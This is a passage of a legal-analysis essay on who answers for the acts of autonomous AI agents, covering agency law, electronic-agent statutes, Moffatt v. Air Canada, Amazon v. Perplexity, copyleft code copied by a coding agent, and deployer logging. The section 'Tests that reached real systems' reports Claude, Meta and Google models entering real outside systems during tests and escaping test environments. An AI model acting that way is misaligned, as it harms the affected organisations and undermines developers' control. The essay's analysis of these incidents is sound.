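An agent can give the provider more control over what is published. Once the café owner had downloaded a tune, the provider could not stop her from publishing it. If the agent runs on the provider's computers and posts the advertisement itself, the provider can first compare the tune with known songs and refuse to post a match. This control strengthens one element of vicarious copyright liability, though the song's owner would still have to prove that the provider had a direct financial interest. The café owner keeps cruder controls, since she can insist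 on approving each advertisement, limit the agent's access, or not use it.

### When a principal answers for someone else's wrongs

The law of agency applies when one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employer answers for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. A delivery company pays when its driver hits a cyclist on the route, but usually not when the driver has borrowed the van for a private trip. The common justifications are that the employer controls the work, profits from it and can insure against its risks.

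A client generally does not answer for the wrongs of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work. There are exceptions, such as when the client carelessly chose an incompetent contractor or when the work is especially dangerous.

An AI agent chooses its own steps, as a contractor does, but the user can interrupt it at any moment, as an employer can interrupt an employee. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of the case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so American law does not reach the question of which one the agent resembles more. A program cannot agree to act for anyone, and it has no money to pay for breaking its duties.

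Where liability depends on fault, an unreviewed agent's mistakes can leave no one liable. An employer is liable for a human employee's carelessness. But a program cannot be careless in the legal sense, so the victim has to find a careless person among those who designed it, chose it, set it up or left it unsupervised, and all of them may have acted reasonably. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing people with AI. One way to apply that idea is to make the company pay whenever the same conduct would have been careless in a human employee.

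Copyright liability does not depend on fault, so treating the AI agent as the user's instrument can leave her worse off than if she had hired a person. Suppose the café owner had paid a human advertising agency to compose the tune and post the advertisement. The agency would be the obvious direct infringer, and she would be liable only if vicarious liability applied. If the AI agent is her instrument, the posting is her own act and she is strictly liable, even though she knows as little about the tune as she would have if the agency had composed it.

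### What the rules on electronic agents settle

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, covers software that acts without review. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without an individual's review. Under section 14, such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing or read the terms.

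Suppose the video site requires advertisers to confirm that they hold the rights to their music and to indemnify the site against claims, and the café owner's agent ticks the box. Under Section 14, she cannot escape the contract merely because she never saw it, so she may have to pay the site's legal costs as well as damages to the song's owner. Another section lets an individual undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it does not cover mistakes made by her own agent.

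Section 14 is about forming contracts, so it does not determine who answers to an outsider such as the song's owner. It also does not establish whose agent the program is, which is open to question when a provider runs it and a user instructs it. A federal statute from 2000 makes the same gap explicit by recognizing contracts that electronic agents form as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

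The official comments on the model law describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset rules. They foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

### Blaming the machine

A few defendants have tried to blame the software. In 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but another page on the site correctly said that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

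In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's argument implied that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

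The decision does not bind other courts. It also offers little guidance on how a deployer and its supplier should divide a loss, because only the airline was before the tribunal.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. If the café owner's agent had falsely accused a rival, neither she nor the provider could blame the agent. Each could still blame the other, and AB 316 does not specify how to divide the loss between them.

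California's rule probably does not help the song's owner. Copyright is federal law, and a state cannot remove the volitional conduct requirement from a federal claim. A provider can therefore still argue in a copyright case that an automatic response was not its own act, even though California has ruled out a similar argument in other cases.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American ruling on AI agents concerns Perplexity's web browser, Comet, which has an optional assistant that can find and buy products. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that on Amazon's site, the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

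Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in a way that would let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026, a trial court barred the assistant from the store.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that ban on August 4. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the statute applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*,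 2026), so the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the user. A similar California statute also covers anyone who causes the access, but the court reached the same result under it.

The court limited its ruling to these facts and statutes, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the assistant does. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) suggests the outcome might have been different if Perplexity had controlled the assistant more closely or if its servers had contacted Amazon's directly. The law firm ZwillGen adds that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had permission.

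Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, describing the assistant as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. The case continues in the trial court. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The ruling depended on which computers communicated with Amazon, so correcting those facts could reopen the question.

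If a copyright court borrowed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the answer in variant C would depend on where the agent runs. The café owner would be the publisher if the agent worked through her own browser, but the provider might be the publisher if the agent uploaded the advertisement directly from the provider's servers. She probably cannot tell which kind of agent she has, and the distinction does not depend on who could have prevented the copying.

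In comments added to McCarthy's article, Goldman compares the case to *Cablevision* and expects courts to look closely at what a provider does to assist its users. Past some "undefined and currently invisible" line, the provider would become the one who acted. Goldman also asks what the ruling means for users. The court worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of people who use an AI-assisted browser, but its own answer also makes the user the person who accessed the site. Amazon can still enforce its terms against its customers. Constantin reports that when Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September, it reminded customers in an on-screen notice that they had agreed to those terms.

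### A copyleft function in a commercial product

Software firms already let agents add code to their products, so a coding example shows how a claim might pass from one party to another. Suppose a company that sells accounting software lets a coding agent add code to the product without anyone's approval. A programmer asks the agent to make invoices load faster. The agent adds a function that closely follows one from an open-source project, and the company ships the new version to its customers.

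The project uses the GPL, a copyleft license. Anyone may copy and change the code, but anyone who distributes a program based on it must use the same license and make the source code available. The company, which keeps its source code secret, is the deployer, and the programmer is the user. Another company developed the model and provides the agent.

The function's author would first have to show that the agent copied protected expression. Some short functions contain none, because there are only a few sensible ways to write them. If the author succeeds, ignoring the license can be copyright infringement. A court held this for open-source licenses in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, cited in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026). The author of free software for model railroads had sued a company that used his code commercially without following the license.

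*The deployer.* The accounting company distributed the function, so it is directly liable whether or not it also made the copy. Its ignorance could reduce statutory damages if the agent left out the copyright notice and nothing else warned the company. A court is more likely to order the company to pay and stop distributing the function than to make it publish its source code. The company may publish the code to end the dispute, as several companies did after developers of BusyBox, another GPL program, sued them, but rewriting one function is usually cheaper. Version 3 of the GPL restores the license of a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of the author's notice.

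The result would differ if customers used the software only through a website. The ordinary GPL requires source code only from those who distribute copies, but a stricter version, the AGPL, also covers online use.

The programmer who used the assistant is the employer's agent in the legal sense, so the employer answers for any infringement the programmer committed on the job. The programmer could in theory be personally liable too, but did not choose the function and has less money than the employer.

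*The developer.* The instruction mentioned no existing code, so the author can argue that the provider's service made the copy. After *Cox* and *Doe v. GitHub*, the author's other claims against the provider are limited. The accounting company might have an indemnity from the provider. But merged code is always combined with other software, so an exclusion for combined outputs could defeat the company's claim.

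A customer, such as a shop that runs the accounting software, copies it into its computer's memory, which could in principle infringe. The shop has a good defense under the GPL, which lets anyone run the program. It is more likely to lose a feature while the company rewrites it. Customers can also try to enforce a license themselves. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which bought Vizio televisions, has sued Vizio in California, arguing that buyers can demand source code under the GPL.

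These problems can arise without an AI agent, because programmers have always copied code. Jahanshahi and colleagues traced such copying across almost all public open-source software. In 39.4% of the combinations of projects they examined, the two licenses (or the lack of one) created a potential violation. These violations are not proven, but the figure suggests that companies cannot rely on a project's own license label. A project that an agent copies from may contain code that belongs to someone else.

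### A discovery that two teams may have made

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resembles part of CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

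Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one family, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic says people supplied the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, while the agents decided which candidates looked interesting. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

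Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts of his dissertation and related analyses in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that people contributed more scientific knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists.

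Anthropic has answered the suspicion about the drafts. According to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, the company did not train Claude on user transcripts and its biology team cannot access them.

Both accounts may be right. Earlier studies had already identified one of the enzymes, and two groups that search similar public data can notice the same pattern. But neither side's statement is something that an outsider can check. Five records together could come close to settling the matter:

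- dated copies of Mestre's drafts, to establish what he had found and when
- the date when training of the model ended, since the weights cannot contain drafts that he wrote later
- a search of the training data for distinctive passages from the drafts
- the access history of his account
- the agents' full instructions and action logs, including anything that people changed during the 21 hours

Anthropic holds all but the first of these five items. An independent examiner could compare all five in confidence, without publishing Mestre's research or the company's training data. The examiner could also use the agents' logs to test Mestre's theory, because they would show how much people had told the agents to look for.

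Copyright would not help Mestre much even if the drafts had reached the agents, because it protects the wording of a dissertation and anyone may use the facts in it. He would more likely have to rely on what Anthropic had promised about the privacy of his account. As for scientific credit, a human team that unknowingly repeated his finding would be expected to acknowledge it once he came forward, and there seems to be no reason why using agents should change that.

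### Tests that reached real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

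When a developer tests its own model, it is also the provider, the deployer and the user. No customer chose the goal or skipped a review, so responsibility toward the affected organizations starts with the developer. If an outside firm had set up the test, the developer might try to shift some of the loss to that firm. Clients are usually not liable for what their contractors do, but this rule would protect the developer less if a court considered such tests especially dangerous work, and it would not excuse the developer's own failure to supervise.

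Even if the developer is responsible, a court must still decide which law applies. The federal hacking statute requires intentional access without permission, and a company that believes it is attacking a simulation does not intend to enter anyone's real system. Under negligence law, which fits better, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have confirmed that the test was isolated and watched it closely enough to stop it. The law treats a model as an instrument, so the recklessness that Anthropic attributed to its models does not automatically count as the company's, but it is evidence of how much supervision the next test needs. The affected organizations may also struggle to recover their main loss, the cost of investigating, because many courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence.

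Regulators can act without waiting for a private lawsuit. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

### What deployers could log, scan and approve

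The accounting company could do several things before it ships a product, and they catch different kinds of copying.

| Precaution | If the agent fetched the source | If the code came from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log of every source the agent opened | Identifies the source, if someone reads the log | Shows nothing |
| Check the licenses of declared components | Misses code that the agent pasted in | Misses it too |
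| Compare new code with an index of public code | Finds it, if the source is in the index and the changes are small | The same |
| Have a person approve each change | Works if the reviewer sees the source | Works only if the reviewer recognizes the code |

A log of fetched sources is easy to keep. It should record each address, the text received, the license, the instruction, the model version and who approved the result. The accounting company could then show that a function came from a particular project, or that the agent never opened that project.

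A log of the sources an agent opens cannot rule out copying from memory, because the agent opens no source when it reproduces a function from its weights. A log that shows no copying may even do harm if a company treats it as proof of originality.

Companies may also hesitate to keep records that an opponent can use against them. A log entry showing that the agent opened a file marked "GPL" makes it hard for the company to argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem, even if nobody read the entry. Before *Cox*, providers had a similar reason not to look for copying in their outputs. Courts could reduce this incentive by counting missing logs against a company that let an agent work unsupervised.

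License scanners are common in software firms, but many of them read only the list of components that a project declares, which does not show a pasted function. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that such lists revealed just 2.43% of the copying they detected. The accounting company would need a tool that compares the code itself, such as the one Gurioli and colleagues built. A match does not prove memorization, but the company mainly needs to know whether it can ship the code.

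Human approval is most useful when a mistake is visible and hard to undo, such as a false claim about a competitor or a payment to the wrong supplier. It does little to catch hidden copying unless the reviewer also sees the log or the result of a scan. A programmer who has to approve 200 changes a day will soon approve them without reading them, and the company will have a record of reviews that did not really take place. It would be better to let small changes through after an automatic scan and stop only those with a match, a missing license or a long passage from a fetched file.

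What is reasonable depends on the deployer. A software firm can scan its code at every merge. The café owner has no comparable tool for melodies, and she could not interpret a log of everything her agent opened. Her agent's provider could scan the tune and show her one short warning before the agent posts anything. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight and logs from companies that use high-risk systems, but jingles and invoice software would not normally fall into that category.

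### Whether responsibility moves toward the provider

Much of the case for holding a user responsible is that she can review an output and reject it. She loses that chance as agents take over more steps. The provider determines how the agent searches, whether it prefers licensed sources, whether it compares its work with known songs or code, and when it stops to ask the user. On this argument, the provider's share of responsibility should grow as the user reviews less, because the provider designed the process that replaced her review.

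This argument clearly serves deployers, but providers have a good reply, which is that the deployer chose to remove the review. The accounting company switched off approval, gave the agent permission to merge and saved the cost of a reviewer. Like an employer who sends out a new employee without supervision, it cannot complain that nobody was watching. If the provider had to pay for everything an unsupervised agent did, deployers would remove reviews that are well worth their cost.

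The reply is convincing for harms that a review would have caught. If the agent publishes a false claim about a rival's hygiene, a review would have stopped it, so the person who chose to skip the review should not be able to pass the whole loss to the provider. The reply is much weaker for a memorized melody that the café owner would have listened to and approved, because her decision to skip the review did not cause that copy to appear.

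It also matters who chose to let the agent act without review. A company that disabled an approval step after a clear warning made that choice knowingly. A café owner mostly accepted the provider's choice if she bought a product that was advertised as needing no attention and posted by default. The provider can strengthen its position by requiring approval unless the user turns it off, and by explaining what the user's approval can and cannot catch.
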